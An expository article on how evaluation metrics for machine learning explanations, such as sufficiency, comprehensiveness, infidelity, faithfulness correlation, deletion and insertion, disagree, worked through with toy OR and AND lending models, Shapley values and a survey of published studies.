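# Competing definitions of faithfulness, completeness and sparsity in explanations of machine learning models

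## What is measured when an explanation is scored?

An explanation of a machine learning model is information that helps a person understand how the model turns its inputs into outputs. Demand for such explanations grew as neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of learned parameters, came into use in lending, medicine and other work where someone is accountable for the result. The research field, known as explainable AI or interpretable machine learning, has produced many explanation methods. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, counted 312 papers that introduced such a method at just twelve conferences between 2014 and 2020.

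Two methods can give different explanations of the same output of the same model. There is usually no known correct explanation to compare them with, because producing one would require already knowing how the model works inside. Researchers have commonly shown a few examples that look reasonable, but they increasingly use formulas that take a model and an explanation and return a score for the explanation's quality. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found more than 400 of these formulas in 362 papers and sorted them into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups are meant to measure whether the explanation matches the model, but the field has no accepted way of measuring this.

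### Models and kinds of explanation

Here, a model is a function f that takes a list of features, x = (x1, x2, …), and returns a number. In a spam filter, the features might be the words of an email and the number the probability that the email is spam. A model that classifies photographs returns one number per class, so the user has to choose which output to explain, usually the class with the highest number. The number for the chosen output is the model's score, and many of the formulas depend on how much it changes when someone alters the input.

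An attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output. For a refused loan, the numbers might be −0.4 for a missed payment, −0.1 for a short employment record and +0.2 for savings. A rationale marks a set of features as important without giving them numbers. For example, a program that classifies a hotel review as negative might highlight the words "dirty sheets". A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the complicated one, either for all inputs or only near one input. A hospital might use a three-line checklist as a rough account of a neural network that predicts heart attacks. Other kinds of explanation include similar cases from the training data and explanations in prose.

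### Properties and their formulations

Evaluations often measure four qualities. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. If the loan model ignores savings, an attribution that assigns importance to savings is unfaithful, even if it looks sensible. Completeness is how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers. Nauta and colleagues, who call faithfulness "correctness", describe it as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth". Simplicity is how little effort a reader needs to understand the explanation, and its usual proxy is sparsity, the use of few features or parts. Robustness is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. If two loan applicants' incomes differ by ten euros and the model treats them alike, their explanations should be similar.

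Researchers choose where to draw the boundaries between these properties. Dembinsky and colleagues treat completeness as part of faithfulness because, they argue, an explanation misrepresents the model if it shows only one of several relevant features or adds irrelevant ones. Nauta and colleagues keep the two separate. "Completeness" also has several narrower technical meanings.

All four are properties, meaning qualities stated in words. Measuring a property requires a formula, called a formulation of the property, and there is nearly always more than one reasonable formulation. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, make the same distinction between properties and metrics, and note that different metrics for one property may lead to different conclusions.

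Scores for explanations can disagree because they measure different properties or because they define the same property differently. Similarly, population and land area rank cities differently because they are different definitions of size, while someone who wants a large, cheap city may have to trade one property for the other. If a model uses two hundred features and its user has time for three, the user has to give up some completeness or some simplicity. If two engineers both want the most faithful explanation but compute different formulas and pick different winners, they may not have to give up anything once they work out which question each of them meant to ask. In practice the two problems are hard to separate, because anyone who tests whether robustness reduces faithfulness has to choose a definition of each, and a different choice may change the result.

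### A survey of the formulas

Chen, Subhash and colleagues at Harvard sorted the formulations themselves in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey presented at a workshop in 2022 and revised in 2024. They went through five years of papers from ICML and NeurIPS, two of the largest machine learning conferences, followed the citations, listed the terms in use and searched Google Scholar for each. Then they rewrote the formulas in a single notation, which shows when two formulas with different names are the same. Their procedure was looser than that of Dembinsky and colleagues, who logged 1,459 articles under a standard protocol for systematic reviews, so the Harvard survey is better evidence of how varied the formulas are than of how often people use each one.

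Almost everything they found went into four groups:

| Group | What the formulas measure |
|---|---|
| Robustness (also sensitivity) | How much the explanation changes when the input changes, or when the model or the settings of the explanation method change |
| Faithfulness (also fidelity) | How well the explanation captures the way the model really reaches its output |
| Complexity (also compactness) | How much mental effort the explanation demands |
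| Homogeneity | Whether another property, in practice faithfulness, holds equally well for different groups of people |

In the robustness group, a small change in the explanation is usually good, but some tests reverse this. One test replaces a model's learned weights with random ones. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot have depended much on what the model had learned, so Chen and colleagues want a large change in that test. The complexity group is defined in terms of mental effort, but its formulas mostly measure the size of the explanation. Completeness has no group of its own and falls mainly under faithfulness.

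Faithfulness has the most varied formulas, largely because explanations differ in kind. A substitute model makes predictions, so researchers can count how often its predictions differ from the original model's. An attribution predicts nothing by itself, so researchers have to devise a test, and they can choose every detail of it. Typically, they change the features that the explanation marks as important, or the ones it marks as unimportant, and observe how the model's score changes.

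The survey's main criticism is that researchers use one word for different quantities and different words for the same quantity. One team used "completeness" for a comparison between a classifier's accuracy on its full input and its accuracy when given only a handful of human-readable concepts. Others use it for the requirement that attributions match changes in the output exactly. Conversely, some researchers use "robustness" for what others call "stability" or even "fidelity", and Chen and colleagues found that one team's "sufficiency" and another's "pertinent positives" are the same measure. They also found that a formula introduced as a measure of complexity actually measures robustness.

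Clearing up this terminology is hard, and the survey itself is inconsistent. It pairs necessity with the absence of false positives in one subsection and with the absence of false negatives in the next. Gipiškis and Kurasova compared eleven surveys from 2021 to 2025 and found that the same two confusions remained.

Chen and colleagues deliberately leave plausibility, meaning whether an explanation looks right to a person, out of the four groups. Suppose an explanation of a skin cancer classifier highlights the ruler that a doctor laid beside the mole. The explanation may be unfaithful, or the model may really rely on the ruler, in which case the explanation has succeeded by exposing a defect in the model. Chen and colleagues conclude that plausibility is not a useful property of an explanation. They also leave out convincingness, since persuading people is a different task from informing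 them about a model.

Dembinsky and colleagues, by contrast, include plausibility among their seven properties, because an explanation that fits a person's expectations is easier to accept and interpret. But they too warn against scoring explanations by how well they match answers that humans have marked as correct, because this gives low marks to a truthful explanation of a model that reasons badly. The two groups disagree about whether plausibility is worth having, but neither would accept it as a substitute for faithfulness.

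### Two toy models

Many tests of attributions and rationales involve removing features, but most models cannot accept an input with missing values. The usual solution is to replace the removed features with a baseline, which is a list of reference values. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, mention several ways of choosing one, such as an input for which the model's output is close to zero, or the mean of the training data. An all-zero input is another common choice. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) cautions that a neutral baseline, one that carries no information, may not exist.

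Two very small models are enough to show most of the disagreements between formulations, and everything about them can be worked out by hand. Each has three features with values of 0 or 1:

- OR model: f(x) = max(x1, x2) + 0.5·x3
- AND model: f(x) = min(x1, x2) + 0.5·x3

One can picture two lenders. Feature 1 is a steady salary, feature 2 a guarantor and feature 3 a long history with the bank. The OR lender gives a full point to anyone with a salary or a guarantor. The AND lender gives the point only to applicants who have both. Each adds half a point for the history. The applicant in question has all three, so the input is (1,1,1), and both models return 1.5. The baseline is (0,0,0), an applicant with nothing. To keep a subset of the features is to leave those at 1 and set the rest to 0, which gives eight cases:

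| Features kept | Input to the model | OR model | AND model |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1,0,0) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0,1,0) | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0,0,1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 | (1,1,0) | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3 | (1,0,1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2, 3 | (0,1,1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | (1,1,1) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The models differ in the four rows where exactly one of features 1 and 2 is present. In the OR model either feature is enough, so removing one doesn't change the output as long as the other remains. In the AND model both are required, so removing either one when both are present lowers the output by a full point.

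### The Shapley value

The Shapley value is a popular way to turn such a table into an attribution. It comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among the players. Here the features are the players and the model's score is the winnings. Start from the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, in some order, noting how much the score rises at each step. Do this for every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is its average rise. Three features can enter in six orders, and for feature 1 the rises are as follows:

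| Order of entry | Rise from feature 1, OR model | Rise from feature 1, AND model |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the OR model feature 1 earns its point when it arrives before feature 2, in the AND model when it arrives after. Each happens in half of the orders. The general formula gives the same answer without listing the orders. Write v(S) for the model's score when it keeps the set of features S, and K for the number of features. Then the value of feature i is

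φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] · [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave i out. With K = 3 the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one member and 1/3 when it has two. For feature 1 in the OR model, taking S as the empty set, {2}, {3} and {2, 3} in turn, that makes 1/3·1 + 1/6·0 + 1/6·1 + 1/3·0 = 1/2. In the AND model it makes 1/3·0 + 1/6·1 + 1/6·0 + 1/3·1 = 1/2.

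Feature 2 has the same role as feature 1, so it also gets 0.5. Feature 3 raises the score by 0.5 whenever it is added, so it gets 0.5 too. The attribution is therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for both models, which adds up to the 1.5-point difference between the baseline's score and the applicant's.

The tie results from the way the Shapley value divides interactions between features. For values of 0 and 1, min(x1, x2) equals the product x1·x2, and max(x1, x2) equals x1 + x2 − x1·x2. The product is an interaction, an effect that appears only when both features are present. The Shapley value divides every interaction equally among the features involved, a theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1963 and *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) restates. Each feature therefore gets half of +1 in the AND model and 1 plus half of −1 in the OR model, which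 is 1/2 in both cases.

Whether that is a defect depends on what one wants to know. *Shapley Sets* (2023) considers the model x1 + 2·x2·x3, again at (1,1,1). All three features receive equal Shapley values, although changing x2 or x3 moves the output twice as far as changing x1. The paper accepts that equal values make sense as a measure of each feature's contribution to the prediction, but objects that they misdescribe how the model behaves. The same objection applies to the AND lender. Removing the salary lowers the output by a full point and removing the bank history lowers it by half a point, yet both features get 0.5.

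Comparing the applicant with somebody who already has a salary changes the baseline to (1,0,0) and separates the two models. The AND model's attribution becomes (0, 1, 0.5), because the guarantor now completes the pair. The OR model's becomes (0, 0, 0.5), because the guarantor adds nothing to a salary. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) changes the baseline in the same way for the product x1·x2, using integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's slopes along the straight line from baseline to input. The attribution changes from (1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1), and both are correct for their respective baselines.

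This weakens a familiar argument for the Shapley value, that it is the only attribution method with certain desirable mathematical properties. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, observe that people apply it to models in many ways, which differ in how they use the model, the training data and the context of the explanation. The results differ so much that the uniqueness proof loses its meaning, and some versions give credit to features that the model never uses. The version worked out here, which sets absent features to fixed reference values, is what they call Baseline Shapley. They give a uniqueness proof for it, but someone still has to choose the reference values.

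## Why do faithfulness scores disagree about the same explanation?

Even with the same baseline, scores can use different formulas. In the toy models, every score is exact, so any disagreement between them comes from the formulas and not from noise.

### Keeping the rationale or removing it

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer, proposed two ways to score a rationale. Write R for the rationale and f(x) for the probability that the model gives to the class it predicts. Then:

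- sufficiency gap = f(x) − f(x with only R kept); lower is better
- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with R removed); higher is better

A small gap supports the claim that the features in R are enough to produce the output, while high comprehensiveness supports the claim that the output depends on them. In ordinary speech, people express both claims as "these are the features that mattered".

Suppose one explanation of the loan decision names the salary, {1}, and another names the bank history, {3}. The toy scores are not probabilities, but dividing them all by 1.5 would put them between 0 and 1 without changing any ranking.

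| Rationale | Gap, OR model | Comprehensiveness, OR model | Gap, AND model | Comprehensiveness, AND model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| {3} | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

For the OR lender, {1} ranks higher on sufficiency because the salary alone produces most of the score, and {3} ranks higher on comprehensiveness because nothing can replace the bank history. For the AND lender, both rankings reverse.

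The two formulas can disagree only when features interact. If a model adds up separate effects, the gap and the comprehensiveness of any rationale always sum to the applicant's score minus the baseline's, so a rationale that scores better on one also scores better on the other. Feature 3 has a separate effect, and its sum is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 in both models. Feature 1 interacts with feature 2, and its sum is 0.5 in the OR model and 2.5 in the AND model.

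### Checking the numbers in an attribution

An attribution contains numbers, so a tester can check more than which features are on the list. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat the numbers as predictions. The tester lowers the features by the amounts I₁, I₂ and so on. If the attributions are φ₁, φ₂ and so on, the predicted fall in the score is I₁φ₁ + I₂φ₂ + …, and infidelity is the mean squared error of that prediction:

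infidelity = mean over I of [ (I₁φ₁ + I₂φ₂ + …) − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]²

Bhatt and colleagues test a looser claim. They fix a number of features, reset different sets S of that size to the baseline, and compute

faithfulness correlation = correlation over S between the sum of φᵢ for i in S and f(x) − f(x with S removed).

A result near 1 means that removing features with larger attributions lowers the score more, in a nearly linear relation, but the drops can be large or small.

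Removing one feature at a time from the AND lender's applicant lowers the score by 1, 1 and 0.5. Here is how three attributions do when the tester removes single features:

| Attribution, AND model | Faithfulness correlation | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| (10, 10, 5) | 1 | 60.75 |
| (1, 0.9, 0.5) | 0.98 | 0.003 |

Multiplying every attribution by ten leaves the correlation at 1, although the attribution now predicts a fall of ten points in a model whose highest score is 1.5. Adding the same constant to every attribution would not change the correlation either. The attribution in the last row, which is off by a tenth for one feature, scores much better than the inflated one on infidelity but worse on correlation. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how many points a salary is worth, but not to someone who only wants to know which feature counts most.

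The two formulas also assume different units. Infidelity multiplies each attribution by the change in the feature, treating the attribution as a slope, while the correlation formula adds the attributions directly, treating them as contributions to the output. In the toy models each feature drops from 1 to 0, so the slope and the contribution are the same number. They would differ for an income of 40,000 euros, and Yeh and colleagues advise against comparing slopes with contributions.

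Even a single formula can give the same explanation opposite scores when its settings change. If we remove two features at a time, the attribution (1, 1, 0.5) sums to 2 for the salary and guarantor, and to 1.5 for either pair that includes the bank history. The model's output actually falls by 1 and 1.5 respectively, because removing the guarantor has no further effect once the salary is gone. The correlation therefore changes from 1 to −1. For the Shapley attribution (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the correlation is undefined because all sets of equal size have the same sum.

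Infidelity depends on the tester's choices in the same way, and the choice of perturbations largely determines which method scores best. With single removals, (1, 1, 0.5) has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley attribution has one of 0.17. If the tester removes all three features at once, the Shapley attribution correctly predicts a fall of 1.5 and scores 0, while (1, 1, 0.5) predicts 2.5 and scores 1. Yeh and colleagues prove in general that resetting single features makes occlusion, which records the fall from each removal, the best possible explanation. They also prove that tiny changes to single features favour the gradient, the model's slope at the input, and that a particular weighting over sets of features favours the Shapley value.

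### False positives or false negatives?

In their survey of formulas, Chen, Subhash and colleagues classify comprehensiveness under "no false positives", so a high score should mean that the rationale contains few features the model does not need. They classify sufficiency under "no false negatives", meaning that nothing important is missing. DeYoung and colleagues describe comprehensiveness in almost the opposite way, as whether the rationale includes all the features needed for the prediction. A few lines later, though, they take a high score to mean that the rationale influenced the prediction, which is closer to the survey's reading.

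Neither the comprehensiveness formula nor the sufficiency formula penalises false positives, which are features that a rationale includes but the model does not use. Suppose the lenders also record the applicant's favourite colour but ignore it. Adding the colour to the rationale {3} leaves its comprehensiveness at 0.5 in both models. A rationale that lists every feature gets the best possible comprehensiveness, 1.5, and the best possible sufficiency gap, 0.

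The two formulas catch different kinds of omission. The rationale {1} leaves out the guarantor. Adding the guarantor raises comprehensiveness from 0 to 1 in the OR model but leaves it at 1 in the AND model. The sufficiency gap stays at 0.5 in the OR model and falls from 1.5 to 0.5 in the AND model. Low comprehensiveness can therefore be a sign that the rationale lacks a substitute, a feature that can do the same job, while a large sufficiency gap can be a sign that it lacks a partner, a feature the others need in order to work. DeYoung and colleagues' question is the better description of comprehensiveness, provided that "all the features needed" includes substitutes.

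The survey's label is defensible when the size of the rationale is fixed. Subhash and colleagues define both measures for a set proportion of top-ranked features. When DeYoung and colleagues turn an attribution into a rationale, they take as many words as people marked on average in that dataset. If a rationale can hold only three features, including an irrelevant one means leaving out a relevant one. Every false positive then comes with a false negative, and either can explain a low score.

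A smaller discrepancy is that the survey writes both formulas with absolute values. If removing a rationale raises the model's confidence by 0.3, DeYoung and colleagues' comprehensiveness is −0.3, which they regard as a bad sign, while the survey's version gives 0.3, which looks good.

### Three choices behind every score

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give a general account of these reversals. They call two formulations rank-non-equivalent if there is at least one model, one input and one pair of explanations that the formulations rank in strictly opposite orders. The salary and the bank history already prove this for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove it for infidelity as well, with a four-feature model whose full score is 20 and three attributions, each the best on one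 formula:

| Attribution | Its top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency gap (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1, 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2, 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3, 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) gives the exact drop in score from removing each feature alone, so its infidelity is zero. Yet keeping only its top two features retains just 1 of the 20 points. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the reversals do not depend on strange model behavior. This example shows that the formulas can disagree, but not how often they do.

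According to Shanklin and colleagues, every formulation they examine combines three choices. The *comparison* is the set of altered inputs that the tester feeds to the model. The *assessment* is what counts as a good result on each altered input. The *aggregation* is how the results become one number. For comprehensiveness, the comparison is the input without the rationale, the assessment is the fall in the score, and there is nothing to aggregate. For infidelity, the comparisons are the perturbations, the assessment is the squared error with a minus sign, and the aggregation is the mean. The authors rewrite eight formulations in this form, keeping each one's ranking of explanations intact, and sort them into three families:

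| Family | Formulation | What a good explanation does |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Predicts each change in the score |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Gives sums that rise and fall with the changes |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Names features whose removal lowers the score |
| Dependence | Area over the perturbation curve | Ranks features so that removing them in order lowers the score quickly |
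| Dependence | Prediction gap on important features | Names features whose disturbance moves the score, up or down |
| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency gap | Names features that keep the score high by themselves |
| Retained support and invariance | Insertion | Ranks features so that restoring them in order raises the score quickly |
| Retained support and invariance | Prediction gap on unimportant features | Leaves out only features whose disturbance hardly moves the score |

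Some faithfulness metrics differ only slightly. The area over the perturbation curve uses the same score for each altered input as comprehensiveness, but averages the scores as more features are removed. The scheme does not cover methods that change the model itself, such as by retraining it without the features.

Shanklin and colleagues consider three explanations for why people choose different formulations of faithfulness. First, people might have rival ideas of faithfulness. One person might require that the model's internal computation run through the named features, while another requires only that removing those features lower the score. Second, people might share one idea but fill in its details differently. Third, they might all be trying to measure the same quantity, but with errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight formulations fit the second explanation, because faithfulness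 is incompletely specified.

One of their reasons is that all eight use the same evidence to evaluate an explanation, the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. They also have an argument that does not depend on the formulas: faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and accuracy requires a definite claim. A bare list of features makes no definite claim, because a reader may take it to mean that the output depends on those features or that they are enough to produce it. Likewise, a reader may take an attribution as a prediction of how the score will change, a ranking of features by importance, or a way to pick a shortlist. Which claim to test depends entirely on what the explanation is used for.

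The argument about definite claims is the stronger of the two. The formulations share a standard of evidence partly because the scheme includes only those that judge an explanation by the model's scores. The table therefore omits definitions of faithfulness based on the model's internal workings, and cannot show that they are rare or unimportant. Shanklin and colleagues do limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales for prediction models.

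### Are some formulas simply unreliable?

A harsher view is that many of these formulas measure faithfulness unreliably. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, concluded in 2025 that some of them "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Measurement error can't explain all the disagreement, because the salary and the bank history swap places in the toy models even though every score is calculated exactly. But those models have only three features, so we can't infer from them how much measurement error adds when the input is a photograph.

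Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, looked for such errors with reliability tests from psychology. They trained a neural network to sort small photographs into ten classes with 86% accuracy, then used four attribution methods to explain its outputs on 10,000 test images. As a control, they also used an edge detector, which traces outlines in the image without using the network. They then replaced up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, starting with either the most or the least important, and recorded how far the network's score fell. If an explanation is faithful, the score should fall a lot when the most important pixels are replaced first and only a little when the least important are.

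The methods ranked in reverse under the two orders. When the least important pixels were replaced first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient×input, which multiplies each pixel's value by the model's slope, did worst. Gradient×input did best when the most important pixels were replaced first, at least with the dataset's average colour as the replacement.

Tomsett and colleagues trace the reversal to two likely causes. The first is a flaw in how the test removes information. Painting the pixels along an edge with the average colour changes the edge's contrast but leaves it visible, so the information the tester meant to remove is still there. The second is how the test ranks negative values. Gradient×input and SHAP, a family of methods based on the Shapley value, give negative values to pixels that count against the predicted class, and the test replaced the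 pixels with the most negative values first, rather than those nearest zero. Whether a pixel with a large negative value is "least important" depends on what "important" means, which more careful measurement would not settle.

They also checked whether each formula ranked the methods in the same order from one image to the next, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect consistency and 0 for chance. The highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, and researchers often treat anything under 0.65 as unreliable. The test treats each image as a separate rating of the same methods, but the methods' quality may really vary between images. If a method could explain the network well on frogs and badly on trucks, even a perfect formula would give inconsistent rankings. Either way, a method's average score over thousands of images is a poor guide to its explanation of any one of them.

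Tomsett and colleagues found that changing the formula affected the scores more than changing the replacement colour did, which also supports Shanklin and colleagues. When they kept the formula and switched from the average colour to a random one, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.57 to 0.77, depending on the explanation method. When they kept the average colour and compared a formula that removes pixels in order of importance with a correlation formula that removes single pixels, the correlation was between 0 and 0.34. These results come from one network and one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues offer them as an illustration that such scores can be unreliable, not as a general law.

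*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022), by Chan, Kong and Liang, introduces "diagnosticity" to find out which formulas to trust. This is the probability that a formula rates explanation u as more faithful than explanation v, given that u really is more faithful. Measuring it requires knowing in advance which explanation is more faithful. Chan and colleagues therefore compare faithful explanations with random ones, where there is little doubt about the answer. A formula that often rates the random explanation as more faithful is a poor measure under any definition of faithfulness. But passing this test does not settle whether the salary or the bank history is the more faithful explanation, because neither is random.

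In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) construct small networks by hand, including networks for AND and OR, so that they know how each model works and can compare attributions with expected values. They too suspect that popular metrics are often just heuristics and may misrank methods. Yet their benchmark lists no correct attribution for arbitrary logical formulas, even though they know the logic completely, and its default measure is infidelity. Knowing a model completely is therefore not enough to determine how to divide credit among its inputs, as one would expect if faithfulness were incompletely specified.

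Faithfulness scores can disagree because of measurement error or because their formulas measure different things, and an engineer can often tell which. Bhatt and colleagues cannot try every set of pixels in an image, so they sample some and warn that the resulting correlation may be inaccurate. If a disagreement shrinks as the sample grows, it was measurement error, but if it remains after every set has been tried, as in the toy models, the formulas measure different things. Disagreements that come from the choice of replacement values for removed features are harder to classify, and Shanklin and colleagues accept that they may be either kind.

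### How often do the scores disagree?

The results of DeYoung and colleagues show a mild real-world case of this disagreement. They scored three ways of finding the important words in a text: attention weights, which the network itself assigns to words as it reads; gradients; and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the text. In five of the seven datasets, attention scored better than gradients on the sufficiency gap but worse on comprehensiveness. The sufficiency gaps in those five differed by at most 0.015, so some of the differences may be due to chance. LIME scored best on both measures in six datasets. It may have an advantage because it learns from altered texts much like those used to compute the scores.

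Barr and colleagues later documented more conflicts in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), and the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which attribution method is the most faithful. In 2025 Azzolin and colleagues studied graph neural networks, which process linked items such as the atoms of a molecule. According to Shanklin and colleagues, that work puts the metrics into a common form with adjustable parameters and recommends setting the parameters to suit the task, which fits the idea of an incomplete specification. Azzolin and colleagues also doubt whether faithfulness is always "a sensible design goal" for such networks. Shanklin and colleagues resist this more pessimistic conclusion and think that researchers faced with conflicting scores should keep testing but say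 which claim they are testing.

Formulas from different families can also agree in practice. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), a benchmark of explanation methods and metrics, found that formulas which alter pixels step by step and formulas which correlate attributions with outputs tended to rank methods similarly. The amount of disagreement depended heavily on the explanation method being tested. The paper warns that a researcher who picks several metrics with similar mechanisms may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

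Prose explanations have the same problem, although they are scored with different kinds of metrics. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applies two pass-fail tests of faithfulness to explanations from four language models, on about 310 common-sense questions per model. The tests disagreed on an average of 48% of the explanations, with a range of 36% to 54% across models. One test was clearly easier to pass, since an average of 104 explanations per model passed only that test and 46 passed only the other. The tests must also differ in more than strictness, because otherwise every explanation that passed the harder test would have passed the easier one too.

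## How much does the result depend on how features are removed?

For the toy lenders, removal is simple, because 0 means that the applicant has no salary, guarantor or history. A photograph has no such value. A black patch can look like a shadow to the network, and a grey one like a road. Researchers who score explanations of image classifiers have tried many replacements:

| Replacement | What takes the place of the removed pixels |
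|---|---|
| Zero | The value 0, which is black or mid-grey depending on how the pixels are scaled |
| Mean | The average colour of the dataset or of the image |
| Blur | A smoothed copy of the same region |
| Noise | Random values |
| Shuffling | Pixels from elsewhere in the image |
| Borrowed content | Part of a random training image |
| Generated content | Whatever a program predicts from the pixels that remain |

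A few models don't need replacement values for removed features. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) point out in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* that vision transformers, which process an image as a list of patches, can omit some of the patches. *READ* (2026), a paper on explaining video models, tests attributions both by filling the removed regions with the clip's mean and by dropping those regions.

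### Deletion and insertion

The two most popular scores of this kind are deletion and insertion. Both use only the order in which an attribution ranks the features. For deletion, the tester replaces the most important feature and records the model's score, then replaces the second as well, and continues until nothing original is left. For insertion, the tester starts from a fully replaced input and restores the features, again beginning with the most important. If Tᵢ is the set of the i highest-ranked features out of d, then:

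- deletion = average over i of f(x with Tᵢ removed); lower is better
- insertion = average over i of f(x with only Tᵢ kept); higher is better

These averages are the areas under two curves. They extend comprehensiveness and sufficiency to every size of rationale, and they conflict in the same way. With 0 as the replacement, the lenders' applicant gives:

| Ranking | Deletion, OR model | Insertion, OR model | Deletion, AND model | Insertion, AND model |
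|---|---|---|---|---|
| salary, history, guarantor | 0.83 | 1.33 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| history, salary, guarantor | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| salary, guarantor, history | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.33 | 0.83 |

Swapping salary and guarantor doesn't change the scores, so these rows cover all six rankings. Ranking the history second gives the best insertion score and the worst deletion score for the OR lender, and the reverse for the AND lender.

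Some researchers also run deletion from the least important feature upwards. As *READ* notes, this keeps the same features as insertion if the replacement is the same, so it adds no new evidence. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) describes the usual practice as replacing features with zeros for deletion and with blurred values for insertion. When the deletion and insertion scores then disagree, the cause could be the order of removal or the replacement.

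Deletion and insertion scores also favour different kinds of attribution map. A map scores well on deletion if it picks out a small decisive region, because removing that region makes the model's score fall at once. In *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), computing one method's maps on a finer grid improved deletion from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened insertion from 0.402 to 0.340. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) also finds that insertion tends to favour broad maps, and does not rank methods by insertion alone.

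### Different replacements, different winners

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of how the replacement for removed features affects results. It used deletion to score more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images, varying the replacement each time. The model was a ResNet50, a standard image network, trained on the thousand classes of the ImageNet photo collection. The whole study covered 11 replacements and more than 20,000 explanations, some of them for a vision transformer. The deletion ranking changed so much with the replacement that a researcher could favour a chosen method by picking a replacement that suited it.

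Insertion rankings were much steadier on the ResNet50, but Picard and colleagues distrust them because the scores come mostly from unnatural images. They measured how unnatural each altered image was by its distance, in the network's internal representation, from the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from highly unnatural images, while most of the deletion score came from fairly natural ones. Insertion starts from an image in which every pixel has been replaced, so it rewards whichever method gets the network out of that state in the fewest steps. This would explain why the ranking hardly depends on the replacement, but it is an inference, since they did not check whether the ranking becomes unstable when the unnatural steps are left out. On the transformer, the insertion ranking was less steady.

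They also argue that the problem arises even in a weighted sum, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. Setting feature i to zero lowers the score by wᵢxᵢ, so the deletion metric is lowest when features are removed in descending order of wᵢxᵢ. Their first proposition is that gradient×input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE, which averages the model's scores over random masks, all produce this order and are therefore optimal. If a tester instead adds a random number between 0 and 1 to each removed feature, the change in the score depends on the weight alone. Their second proposition is that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, are optimal in this case.

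Take weights (3, 1), input (1, 5) and b = 0, so that the score is 8. Zeroing the features lowers it by 3 and 5. Equal noise on each feature changes it in the ratio 3 to 1. By size of change, then, zeroing puts feature 2 first and noise puts feature 1 first. But deletion rewards low scores, not large changes, so the sign of the noise matters:

| What the tester does to a removed feature | Deletion, feature 1 first | Deletion, feature 2 first | Better order |
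|---|---|---|---|
| Sets it to 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2, 1 |
| Adds noise between 0 and 1 | 9.75 | 9.25 | 2, 1 |
| Subtracts noise between 0 and 1 | 6.25 | 6.75 | 1, 2 |
| Replaces it with noise between 0 and 1 | 4.25 | 2.75 | 2, 1 |
| Replaces it with a dataset mean of (0, 4) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1, 2 |

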